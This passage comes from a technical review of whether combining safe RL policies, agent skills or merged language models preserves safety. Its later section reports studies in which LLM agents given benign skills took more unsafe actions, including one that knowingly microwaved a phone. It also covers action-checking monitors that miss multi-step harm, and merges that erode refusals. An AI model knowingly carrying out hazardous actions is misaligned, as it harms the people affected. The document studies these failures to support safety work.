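| Right policy | 0.01% | 1% | 98.99% |
| Combined policy | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

Each source policy drives into the pit 1% of the time, but the combined policy does so a third of the time. Each source policy rates the other's side even lower than the pit, so the pit becomes the compromise when they are combined.

The paper measures disagreement with a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order 1/2:

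$$D(s) = -2\ln\sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}$$

This is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if they have no actions in common. At the pit it is about 7. With $\alpha = 1$, the true optimal value $Q^*$ for the average of the two rewards satisfies

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C^*(s,a)$$

where $C^*$ is the largest discounted total of future disagreement that any sequence of actions could produce. A second bound limits how much the combined policy loses by adding up $C^*$ along its route. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions have infinite divergence, so the bounds then guarantee nothing. They also concern reward plus the entropy bonus, and do not limit a separate cost.

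In the paper's main test, a real robot arm had to stack Lego blocks without hitting an obstacle. The stacking policy hit the obstacle in all 10 runs and completed the stack in 3. The avoidance policy never completed the stack. The combined policy stacked the blocks and avoided the obstacle in all 10 runs. The avoidance policy's training had also rewarded it for moving towards the target block, so the two policies probably agreed on much of the route. With only 10 runs, the combined policy's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

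### Correcting for future disagreement

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* replaces the bound with an exact correction. For equal weights and $\alpha = 1$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^*(s,a) &= Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C(s,a) \\
C(s,a) &= -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sum_{b} \sqrt{\pi_1(b \mid s')\,\pi_2(b \mid s')}\; e^{-C(s',b)}\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The correction is large for actions that lead to states where the policies disagree. If the run ends after the choice at the pit, the correction reduces the value of approaching the pit by about 3.2 with $\gamma = 0.9$. It wouldn't change the choice at the pit, because averaging the values there already gives the right answer for the average of the two rewards. The remaining danger comes from those rewards, which are no lower for the pit than for either side.

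The paper tested the correction on a task where one place gives a reward of 1 to the first source only, another gives 1 to the second only, and a third gives 0.75 to both. With equal weights, the third place is best, because it is worth 0.75 and the others are worth 0.5 each. In a grid, both plain averaging and GPI performed poorly, while the corrected policy was optimal. The correction also helped simulated robots, including a reaching arm and a four-legged walker. But the agent has to learn a correction for each pair of policies, and this becomes much harder with more than two policies.

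Even a perfect correction gives only the best policy for the average of the sources' rewards. If one of ten sources penalises a collision by 5 and the other nine each reward it by 1, the average reward for colliding is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, show this kind of trade-off in a simulated robot arm. When the arm added its values for avoiding a block and reaching a target, it moved through the forbidden space. They then gave avoidance priority by allowing only actions whose avoidance value was within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The arm chose among those by their value for reaching the target, and it stayed out of the forbidden space even before further training.

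In a simpler navigation test, the same method caused no collisions, but the agent sometimes got stuck inside an arch-shaped obstacle on its way to the goal. This happened because the value for reaching the goal was still calculated as if the agent could drive through the obstacle. Retraining that value on stored data, using the agent's restricted behaviour, led the agent to go round the obstacle.

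The agent can use the allowance $\varepsilon$ at every step, so even if the avoidance values are exact, the total loss in avoidance value can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable $\varepsilon$ can be hard to choose.

### Blending diffusion policies

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions over several steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, the direction in which the actions become more likely. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine two such policies in *Compose Your Policies!* by taking a weighted average of their scores. They test weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the highest success rate.

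Some weighted average of the two scores is provably at least as accurate as the better one, and usually more accurate, because their errors partly cancel. The proof assumes that both networks estimate the same true score. That assumption is reasonable for two policies trained on the same task with different cameras or network designs, but policies trained for different objectives have no single true score to estimate.

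Cao and colleagues also argue that a weighted average prevents extreme behaviour because it stays between the source policies' scores. But the pit is also between the two safe sides. If the left policy's steering follows a normal distribution centred on −1 and the right policy's follows one centred on +1, with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{a+1}{\sigma^2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{a-1}{\sigma^2}\right) = -\frac{a}{\sigma^2}$$

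This is the score of a normal distribution centred on 0, so the robot most often steers into the pit.

In a simulated cup-placing task, the source policies succeeded 42% and 62% of the time, and the best blend 86%. But in a task with a hammer, where one policy succeeded 76% of the time and the other never did, no blend exceeded 61%. The experiments did not count collisions. Searching for a good blending weight also means running bad blends, which could be dangerous on a real robot.

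### Blending skills inside the network

*Skill Expansion and Composition in Parameter Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines skills before the network produces any output. Its method, PSEC, stores each skill as a small adjustment to the weights of a shared network. A second network uses the current state to set the strength of each adjustment. For example, a simulated car relied more on its safety skill near obstacles and more on its reward skill on a clear, straight road.

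They compared this with blending the noise estimates of diffusion policies, which is closely related to averaging scores, and with blending the final actions. The tests used 17 tasks from a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from recorded data, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. These are the average results:

| What the agent blends | Driving: reward | Driving: cost | Robot movement: reward | Robot movement: cost |
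|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.58 | 3.20 |
| Noise estimates | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| Network weights (PSEC) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

PSEC's average cost was below the limit of 1 on every task, though it reached 0.95 on one. Blending noise estimates looks safe when cost is averaged across the nine driving tasks, but it exceeded the limit on three of them. PSEC's extra safety came with less reward, especially in the robot movement tasks.

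The comparison is good evidence that where an agent blends its skills can affect safety. It is weaker evidence that safe skills remain safe when combined, because only one of the skills was trained for safety. Liu and colleagues also trained PSEC's blending network on a few demonstrations chosen for both high reward and low cost, so the training data included examples of the desired balance. They do not prove a limit on the cost. Averaging networks' weights, as engineers also do with language models, does not generally average their behaviour, because a network's output is not usually linear in its weights.

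### Using disagreement as a warning

An agent can also let one policy choose the action and use the other policies or values to detect trouble. Suppose five networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predict that an action will have a cost of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The average is 0.5, which is below a limit of 1, so an agent that uses the average would accept the action. An agent that treats disagreement as a warning would notice the 2.0 and stop or switch to a backup policy.

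As with Safe-Comp, the backup policy must be safe from the state where it takes over. The networks may also all make the same mistake. If their training data never included a canal, all five might predict that driving into one is safe.

Policies trained for different objectives often disagree about actions harmlessly. The north and south policies disagree at the junction, but both paths are safe. Such disagreement is better evidence of whether the policies can be blended than of whether they are safe. The correction for soft policies, $C$, measures this, and a large value means that the averaged values are far too optimistic. A small value does not show that the action is safe, because both policies may choose to drive into the canal.

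## What changes when each agent in a team recombines its own policies?

In a team, a stored policy is usually a joint policy, which gives an action for every agent. For Zhao and Li, safety means that the team's total return never falls below that of the best joint policy in the library. This definition sets no limit on cost.

The simplest way to bring GPI to a team is for each agent to apply it separately, which Zhao and Li call independent composition. As an example they cite de Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement*, who control traffic signals for any chosen balance between vehicles and pedestrians without further training. Agent $i$ takes the action

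$$\pi_i(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\,\max_k\, Q_i^k(s,a)$$

Here $Q_i^k(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return under its own objective if it takes action $a$ now while its teammates follow joint policy $k$, and everyone follows $k$ afterwards. The agent calculates this value from its successor features. Zhao and Li prove that this rule is not safe in general.

### Two robots and a gate

Suppose two warehouse robots each choose the left or the right aisle. Each aisle ends at a gate that opens only if both robots are there, and each robot can then collect a large parcel worth 10. Robot 1 can collect a small parcel worth 2 on the way if it goes left, and robot 2 can collect one worth 1 on the way if it goes right. The rewards are separable because, in any state, each robot's reward depends only on its own action.

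The library contains a left plan, which sends both robots left and earns 22, and a right plan, which sends both right and earns 21. Each robot compares these values:

| Robot | Aisle | Value if the other follows the left plan | Value if the other follows the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | Left | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 11 |

Robot 1's highest value is 12, so it goes left. Robot 2's highest value is 11, so it goes right. Neither gate opens, and the team earns 3, far less than either stored plan would earn.

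The value of 12 applies only if robot 2 goes left, and the value of 11 applies only if robot 1 goes right. Each robot's environment includes the other robot, which is now following a different plan, so the stored values no longer apply.

### An accurate value can still hurt the team

Zhao and Li's own example also has two agents and two stages. The agents reach state 0 if their first actions match and state 1 if they differ. Their rewards under the new objective are:

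| Stage | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, state 0 | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, state 1 | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored joint policy, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1, and then both take action 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The other stored policy earns 213.

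Under independent composition, both agents start with action 0 because agent 1 expects 33 + 101 = 134 from it and agent 2 expects 56 + 119 = 175. Their actions match, so they reach state 0, where agent 1 can get only 60. The team earns 268. Zhao and Li describe the result as worse than every policy in the library, but in this example it is worse than only the best one. The robots at the gate do worse than both.

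Zhao and Li attribute the loss to agent 1's outdated value estimate, since agent 1 expected 134 and got 93. But agent 2's estimate of 175 was correct. Its choice earned it 22 more than it gets under the best stored policy, but reduced agent 1's reward by 41. Agents therefore need to know how their actions affect their teammates' rewards as well as their own.

### When agents can choose separately

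Zhao and Li give two requirements that together make independent composition safe:

- Selection alignment means that the agents can reach the best joint action by each choosing its own best action. If both small parcels were worth 1, going left together and going right together would be equally good, but one robot could pick left and the other right.
- Value validity means that the stored values are still correct when every agent follows the composed policy.

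Alignment holds at the gate as described, because going left together is the only best choice. Validity fails. Taken literally, validity is strong enough to make the rule safe without alignment. If it holds, agent $i$'s highest stored value is its true return under the composed policy $\pi$, so for every stored joint policy $\pi^k$,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \max_{a}\,\max_j\, Q_i^j(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_i^k(s,\pi_i^k(s)) = V_i^{\pi^k}(s)$$

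Adding this up over the agents gives the team's guarantee.

Independent composition is safe when each agent's movements, rewards and stored policies depend only on its own state and actions, because the ordinary GPI theorem then applies to each agent separately. This condition holds for two robots in separate rooms, but not for traffic signals, because a queue at one intersection can spill back to the previous one.

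Zhao and Li also propose a condition called supermodularity. Let $g(a_1,a_2)$ be the team's highest stored value for a pair of actions. With two actions per agent, the condition is

$$g(1,1) + g(0,0) \ge g(1,0) + g(0,1)$$

Zhao and Li state that independent composition earns at least as much as switching the whole team together if a teammate's switch from action 0 to action 1 never reduces an agent's gain from making the same switch. When values are linear in the features, engineers can check this condition using only the task weights and the library.

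The gate is a counterexample because the robots separate and earn 3 even though the condition holds. With left as action 0 and right as action 1, 21 + 22 is greater than 0 + 3. Zhao and Li's proof covers only cases where the team's value is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. An engineer would also have to check that the value has this form before relying on the condition.

### Switching the whole team together

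In synchronised composition, the team finds the joint policy with the highest value in the current state, and every agent takes its action from that policy. This is max-following with the team treated as a single agent.

Let $M(s)$ be the highest value of any stored joint policy in state $s$, and let $k$ be the policy that achieves it. After one step of policy $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma M(s')\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^{\pi^k}(s')\big] = V^{\pi^k}(s) = M(s)$$

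So the team can choose again at the next state without lowering its expected return. Repeating this argument, as in the GPI proof, shows that the team always earns at least $M(s)$. At the gate, both robots go left and earn 22.

The drawback is that the team can choose only joint actions that some stored policy would take. Suppose one policy favours traffic flow at every intersection and another favours short waits at every intersection. If the main road needs flow and the side roads need short waits, the team still has to use the same policy everywhere at any moment.

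### A limit on what agents do together

Safety limits can also depend on the actions of several agents at once. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. For example, two trucks might share a bridge that can hold only one.

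Suppose a team of two trucks has stored two joint policies. In one, truck 1 crosses the bridge while truck 2 waits, and in the other they swap roles. A new objective rewards each truck for crossing. Under independent composition, each truck uses the policy in which it crosses and the other waits, so both cross and the bridge collapses. Both joint policies kept the team in the same safe set, but the shared-set theorem for options does not apply because the combined action comes from neither policy. The theorem covers synchronised composition, though the team can still exceed a budget by switching policies over time, as in the two-roads example.

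If agents could take only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither truck could ever cross. Adalat and colleagues use contracts instead. If truck 2 commits to waiting, truck 1 may cross. Their method checks all the agents' commitments together and gives each agent a list of permitted actions, so that every combination of permitted actions is safe. A learning algorithm then selects the contract that earns the most reward. The guarantee requires a finite model that captures the safety rules exactly.

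### Choosing in turn

Agents can also avoid conflicts by choosing one at a time. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019), the team starts from a base joint policy. Each agent picks the action best for the whole team, given the new choices of the agents before it and the base actions of those after it. Bertsekas proves that the team never does worse than the base policy. The method also scales well. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but choosing in turn requires only 50 comparisons.

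The same idea works with a library of stored joint policies. In each state, the team starts from the best joint policy, and the agents revise their actions one at a time using that policy's values for the whole team. No revision lowers the value, so the proof for synchronised composition still applies. In Zhao and Li's example, agent 1 changes its first action to 1, and the team then earns 321, the highest possible total.

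The agents need to see the full state, choose in a fixed order and hear what the others have chosen. They can also miss a better joint plan. If the library contained only the plan to go right, neither robot would gain by going left alone, so they would earn 21 instead of 22.

### Learning how to combine

Zhao and Li want a team that can serve different goals at once without losing performance. Their method, multi-agent universal successor feature approximators (MA-USFA), has two layers. The lower layer predicts each agent's successor features from inputs that include its teammates' objectives, so the predictions can reflect their likely behavior. The upper layer, called the composer, uses the state, the objectives and the predicted values to choose a stored policy for each agent.

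The method trains the lower layer first and then freezes it. The composer initially makes the same choices as independent composition, then learns to increase the team's reward. After training, the method handles new objectives without further learning.

Zhao and Li argue, without proving it, that MA-USFA does at least as well as either fixed rule because the composer starts from independent composition and only improves on it. But training a neural network on sampled experience can make a policy worse, and independent composition is itself unsafe. Their summary lists MA-USFA's safety as "learned" and synchronised composition as unconditionally safe.

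### The grid and traffic experiments

The first experiment used a 5-by-5 grid in which two agents earned reward near resource cells for 40 steps. If both tried to enter the same cell, one was blocked with probability $\kappa$ and lost 2 points. The library held four joint policies. When both agents wanted the same region, the average team returns were:

| $\kappa$ | Synchronised | Independent | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
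|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

Independent composition performed well only when collisions had no effect. With five agents and $\kappa = 1$, its return fell to −37.00, compared with 47.29 for synchronised composition and 66.34 for MA-USFA. When the agents' objectives favoured separate regions, independent composition earned about 38 at every $\kappa$, while synchronised composition earned about 23.

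MA-USFA performed nearly as well as retraining in these tests, but it did not always meet the definition of safety. In a second set of results for the same four policies with $\kappa = 0.5$, its return was 28.34, below the best stored policy's 31.27. Zhao and Li report collision rates only for independent composition, not for MA-USFA.

Synchronised composition also failed when its values left out the collision penalty. The successor features did not record collisions, so the values could not account for them. With $\kappa = 1$, adding a joint policy that sent both agents to the contested region reduced the return from 31.24 to 7.08. The new policy had the highest predicted value, so the team chose it and collided repeatedly. The proof requires correct values for the whole reward, including the collision penalty, so it did not cover this case.

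In the second experiment, agents controlled 196 traffic signals on a grid of Manhattan streets. In one task all the intersections had the same objective, and in the other each had its own weights for queues, waiting, pressure and speed.

| Objective | Method | Return | Completed trips | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared | Independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
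| Shared | MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Synchronised | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

MA-USFA's advantage is large, but its composer trained on the network for 200 episodes, and the fixed rules had no equivalent step. Zhao and Li did not include retrained policies in this comparison, so only the grid experiment supports their claim that MA-USFA matches retraining. Independent composition did not collapse here, even though the intersections affect one another. Synchronised composition earned 2032 with one stored policy but 1993 with five, so a larger library may have made it slightly worse, but the traffic results have no error bars and such a small difference could be due to chance.

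### New teammates and opponents

Sometimes engineers control only one member of the team. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that uses GPI alongside teammates it has never met. The researchers base the agent's stored values on difference rewards, which estimate the agent's own contribution to the team's reward, so that the values depend less on its old teammates. If a teammate picks up an object, for instance, the agent gets no credit. The researchers acknowledge that improvement over the stored policies is still not guaranteed.

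In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) reports that the method can struggle when the library contains no relevant skills. Nigam proposes successor features that take a description of the teammates' policy as input, much like MA-USFA's lower layer. The agent would have to infer this description while working with its new teammates, so it could act on wrong values in the meantime.

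Opponents are harder still, because they may exploit the agent's choices. Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, study games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. Their agent chooses the action with the best worst-case value across the opponent's replies $b$ and the stored policy pairs $\Pi_i$:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \min_b \min_i Q^{\Pi_i}(s,a,b)$$

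The stated guarantee is that the combined policy does no worse than any stored policy, but the formula guarantees only that it does no worse than the worst one, minus an allowance for errors. Even this weaker claim can fail. Suppose the library has one policy pair, in which the opponent never blocks the exit, so the agent escapes and earns 10. If the new opponent blocks the exit, the agent earns 0.

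In a pursuit game on a 5-by-5 grid, the method gave the agent a good start when the exit moved by one cell. Before any practice on the new task, the agent's values differed by an average of 0.07 from those a standard learner reached after 2,000 episodes, compared with 0.535 for a standard learner that started from scratch. When the exit moved to the far side of the grid, the average difference rose to 0.621, compared with 0.87 from scratch.

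## Do language models and agents built from safe parts stay safe?

Developers also combine learned behaviours when they build agents from language models. They give an agent written instructions for particular tasks, called skills, or merge the weights of several trained models into one. Unlike a source policy with known values, a written skill has no action values. A merged model does not compare its parents' expected rewards before it acts. So no theorem like the one for GPI limits how much worse the combination can be than its parts. TRAM's theorem did not cover its language-model test either.

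The evidence comes mostly from experiments on small and mid-sized models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the strongest current systems.

### Adding harmless skills to an agent

A skill is a short document that explains how to do a kind of task, including which tools to use, in what order, and how to recover from errors. For example, one skill explains how to download an image, edit it, post it with a caption and check that the post appeared. These steps would work equally well for advertising and for spreading disinformation.

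*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the same requests with and without skills. In the runs with skills, the agent received the three most relevant skill documents from a library. The tools, permissions, system instructions and starting conditions stayed the same. The requests came in pairs, one harmless and one related but harmful. Three benchmarks supplied 150 pairs of simulated household tasks, 101 pairs of tasks with online tools and 65 pairs of computer tasks. In the main test, a language model wrote the skills from successful runs on other, harmless requests.

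On average, skills raised accuracy on the harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the unsafe-action rate by 10.3 points, from about 43% to 53%. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. It rose for all five models on all three benchmarks.

Although the averages match, a single model's accuracy and unsafe-action rate can rise by very different amounts. On the computer tasks, Nemotron-30B gained 23.7 points of accuracy, and its unsafe-action rate rose by only 1.2 points. Mistral-24B gained 1.5 points of accuracy, while its unsafe-action rate rose by 16.4 points.

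In one example, the agent was asked to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, it recognised the hazard and refused. With skills, it still recognised the hazard but microwaved the phone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes the same pattern in several other tests, where agents recognise that an action is unsafe and go ahead anyway.

Counting only completed harm would miss many of these failures. Zhang and colleagues compared 316 harmful requests with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent did not complete the harmful objective. Adding skills also changed 11 runs from unsafe to safe. If skills had no effect, we would expect about as many changes in each direction by chance, so 50 against 11 is strong evidence that skills made the agent less safe overall.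 These totals match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B, and the share of incomplete harm may differ for the others.

The study shows that a part can be harmless in content and purpose and still make the whole agent less safe. The canal example was similar, since the south policy was safe on its own path but dangerous on another. However, the study does not show that safe parts made an unsafe whole, because the models already acted unsafely on many harmful requests before they received any skills. It also does not measure whether skills make agents less safe on ordinary requests.

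### Which skills raised the rate most

Even skills written by experts raised the unsafe-action rate, by 12.7 points on average. A library that mixed them with skills from earlier runs raised it by 13.0 points.

The average unsafe-action rate rose to 53.4% because the skills were relevant to the task, not because they made the prompt longer. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents random skills from the same library, the rate was 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. With unrelated text of the same length as the relevant skills, it was 39.1%.

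They also changed the content of the skills for Qwen3-30B. These are its unsafe-action rates, along with the results of checking each action before the agent carried it out:

| What the agent had | Household tasks | Online tools | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skills without the step-by-step procedure | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
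| Skills without the description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Records of the runs behind the skills | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| No skills, with action checks | 38.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% |
| Full skills, with action checks | 44.0% | 6.9% | 20.0% |

Removing the step-by-step procedure from the skills lowered the rate of unsafe actions on every benchmark, and on two of them the rate fell below that of agents without skills. Removing the description had mixed effects. Agents given raw records of the same successful runs also took fewer unsafe actions than agents given the finished skills. Turning a record into a skill changes its length, wording and structure at once, so the experiment does not show which change matters.

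Improving the skills on harmless tasks made the problem worse. On two benchmarks, a language model revised the skills over 100 rounds, and the researchers kept only revisions that improved results on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points on average, but the unsafe-action rate rose by 4.9 points and the rate of completed harm by 5.4. The selection process did not penalise skills that also worked on harmful requests, much as plain GPI ignores a cost missing from the reward.

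### Checking actions before they happen

The action checks in the table came from a language model that reviewed every proposed tool call. It was given the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the details of the call, but not the skills. If it blocked a call, the run ended. It served the same purpose as a safety filter in control, but relied on its own judgement instead of a proof.

The checks cut the unsafe-action rate by 24 to 46 percentage points for the agent with skills. They also reduced the extra risk from adding skills to 5.3 points on household tasks, 3.1 points on computer tasks and zero with online tools. By comparison, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that safety instructions in the prompt typically reduce unsafe behaviour by 5–10%.

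The checks also stopped some harmless tasks, which lowered the accuracy of the agent with skills by 5.8 points on average. It was still more accurate than the original agent, which had neither skills nor checks, but on computer tasks the remaining gain was only one task out of 65. Even with checks, the agent with skills acted unsafely on 44% of the harmful household requests.

A check on each action can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) is a benchmark for this failure, in which each action looks plausible on its own and only the sequence is harmful. Showing the checker the earlier steps, as Zhang and colleagues did, can help it detect this harm. Other 2026 work, including *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues), finds that individually harmless skills can produce harmful behaviour together.

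### How developers merge models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers commonly start with one base model and train separate copies of it further, perhaps one for mathematics and another to refuse harmful requests. The simplest way to merge two copies is to average each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

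Another method, task arithmetic, adds up what each copy learned. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, define a task vector as the difference between a copy's weights and the base model's weights. The merged model is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each change to include. With two copies and both values of $\lambda_i$ at 0.5, this gives the plain average. A variant called TIES first removes small changes and settles conflicts where one copy raised a weight and another lowered it.

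Averaging the weights of two safe models can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and outputs $uvx$ for an input $x$. The base model has weights (0, 0), and two modified copies have (2, 0) and (0, 2). All three models always output 0 because at least one weight is zero. The average of the two copies has weights (1, 1), so its output equals its input. If any nonzero output opens a valve that must stay shut, the averaged model is unsafe for every nonzero input.

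Merging often works well in practice because the copies start from the same base model and stay fairly close to it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the average of two models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{L}{8}\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. The bound resembles Chehade and colleagues' limit on risk, since both add a penalty for mismatch to an average over the parts. But $L$ is generally unknown for a large network, and a model with a low average error can still give dangerous answers to a few rare requests. The bound therefore helps explain why merged models stay competent but does not show that they are safe.

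### Why the safety results for merged models conflict

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise. Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers merged different kinds of models and measured different things.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged aligned models, which are trained to be helpful and safe, with their base models to reduce the overconfidence that this training causes. An equal blend of the two versions of Gemma-3-12B answered 44.1% of questions correctly on a knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the aligned version, and had half the calibration error.

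Its safety depended on the test. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids toxic text, so a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is safer.

| Share of the aligned model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
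| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (aligned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Moving Gemma's weights 10% of the way back to the base model removed about two thirds of its advantage on ToxiGen. The same step removed all of Qwen-2.5-7B's advantage. The WMDP scores changed little, probably because the base models already had most of the knowledge that WMDP tests. A stable WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a merge has preserved safe behaviour.

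All nine Qwen merges that Hu and colleagues tested scored below both parents on ToxiGen, which does not quite support their claim that a merge is always at least as safe as its base model. The shortfall from the base model was at most 2.5 points and could be noise, but the mathematics of merging does not rule out a real decline.

Ma and colleagues instead merged a mathematics skill into models that were already aligned, and measured how often they gave harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. The rate fell from 20% to as low as 9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to as low as 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of this apparent improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. For Mistral-7B, which already gave harmful answers 48% of the time, merging raised the rate. The skill's effect therefore depended on how well aligned the model was beforehand.

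In those tests, the results of four merging methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The choice of method mattered much more in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), where the ability to refuse came from a separate safety-trained copy. Among merged models with 4 billion parameters, plain averaging preserved refusals on at most 25% of harmful requests. Task arithmetic reached 50% and TIES reached 68.5%, both with copies trained for three times the reference period.

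These findings are compatible. When the base model is already aligned, every merge starts from a model with safety training. When one copy supplies the safety training, averaging weakens it along with everything else that copy learned. TIES discards small changes, so it can preserve refusal if that behaviour depends on a few large ones. A method that picks copies by accuracy may leave out the safety copy.

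How much training changes each model's weights also matters. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse harmful prompts with one trained to classify them. The merged models kept refusing but largely lost the ability to classify. In each layer, refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as classification training, so the refusal changes dominated the merge. Testing only refusals would have missed the loss of classification ability.

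Ma and colleagues found another weakness in tests with fixed prompts, which did not predict how well a model withstood deliberate attempts to get round its refusals. Models with similar results on the fixed prompts differed greatly under attack, and some that did poorly under attack had done just as poorly before merging. Tests of agents have a similar problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that different benchmarks rank the same systems in contradictory ways.

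Ma and colleagues also propose a repair that identifies directions in the weights linked to refusal and removes the part of each task vector that lies along them. When they merged a model without refusals into Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 46%, and the repair brought it down to 18% without reducing the model's mathematics score. But merging in an ordinary instruction-following copy also raised the rate, from 20% to 28%, and the repair did not help because that change lay in other directions. Developers would still need to test the merged model itself.

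These results don't show whether merging several safe models produces a safe one. Hu and colleagues merged an aligned model with an unaligned one, and in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* only one of the merged copies supplied the safety training. Both measure how much safety remains when only one of the merged models contributes it.

### Two harmless capabilities that unlock a forbidden one

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) analyzes this question in terms of what agents can do. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can.

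In the formal model, a rule lists the capabilities needed to unlock another. Let $u_1$ be reading records, $u_2$ be sending messages and $f$ be leaking records, with one rule:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$$

The closure of a set of capabilities, $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains $A$ and everything the rules can unlock from it in one or more steps. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$ and $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$, so both sets are safe. But $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$, so their union is unsafe. This example proves Spera's theorem that the union of two safe sets is not always safe.

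The failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule has only one, each capability that a union unlocks traces back to a single starting capability in one of the original sets. That set could already unlock it alone, so joining safe sets adds no danger. The tiny network and the two agents fail for similar reasons, since the network's output stays at 0 unless both weights are nonzero.

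Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logic programming has the same structure, and computer security researchers have long studied how combined permissions can give access that no single permission allows. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and develop ways to check their combined capabilities.

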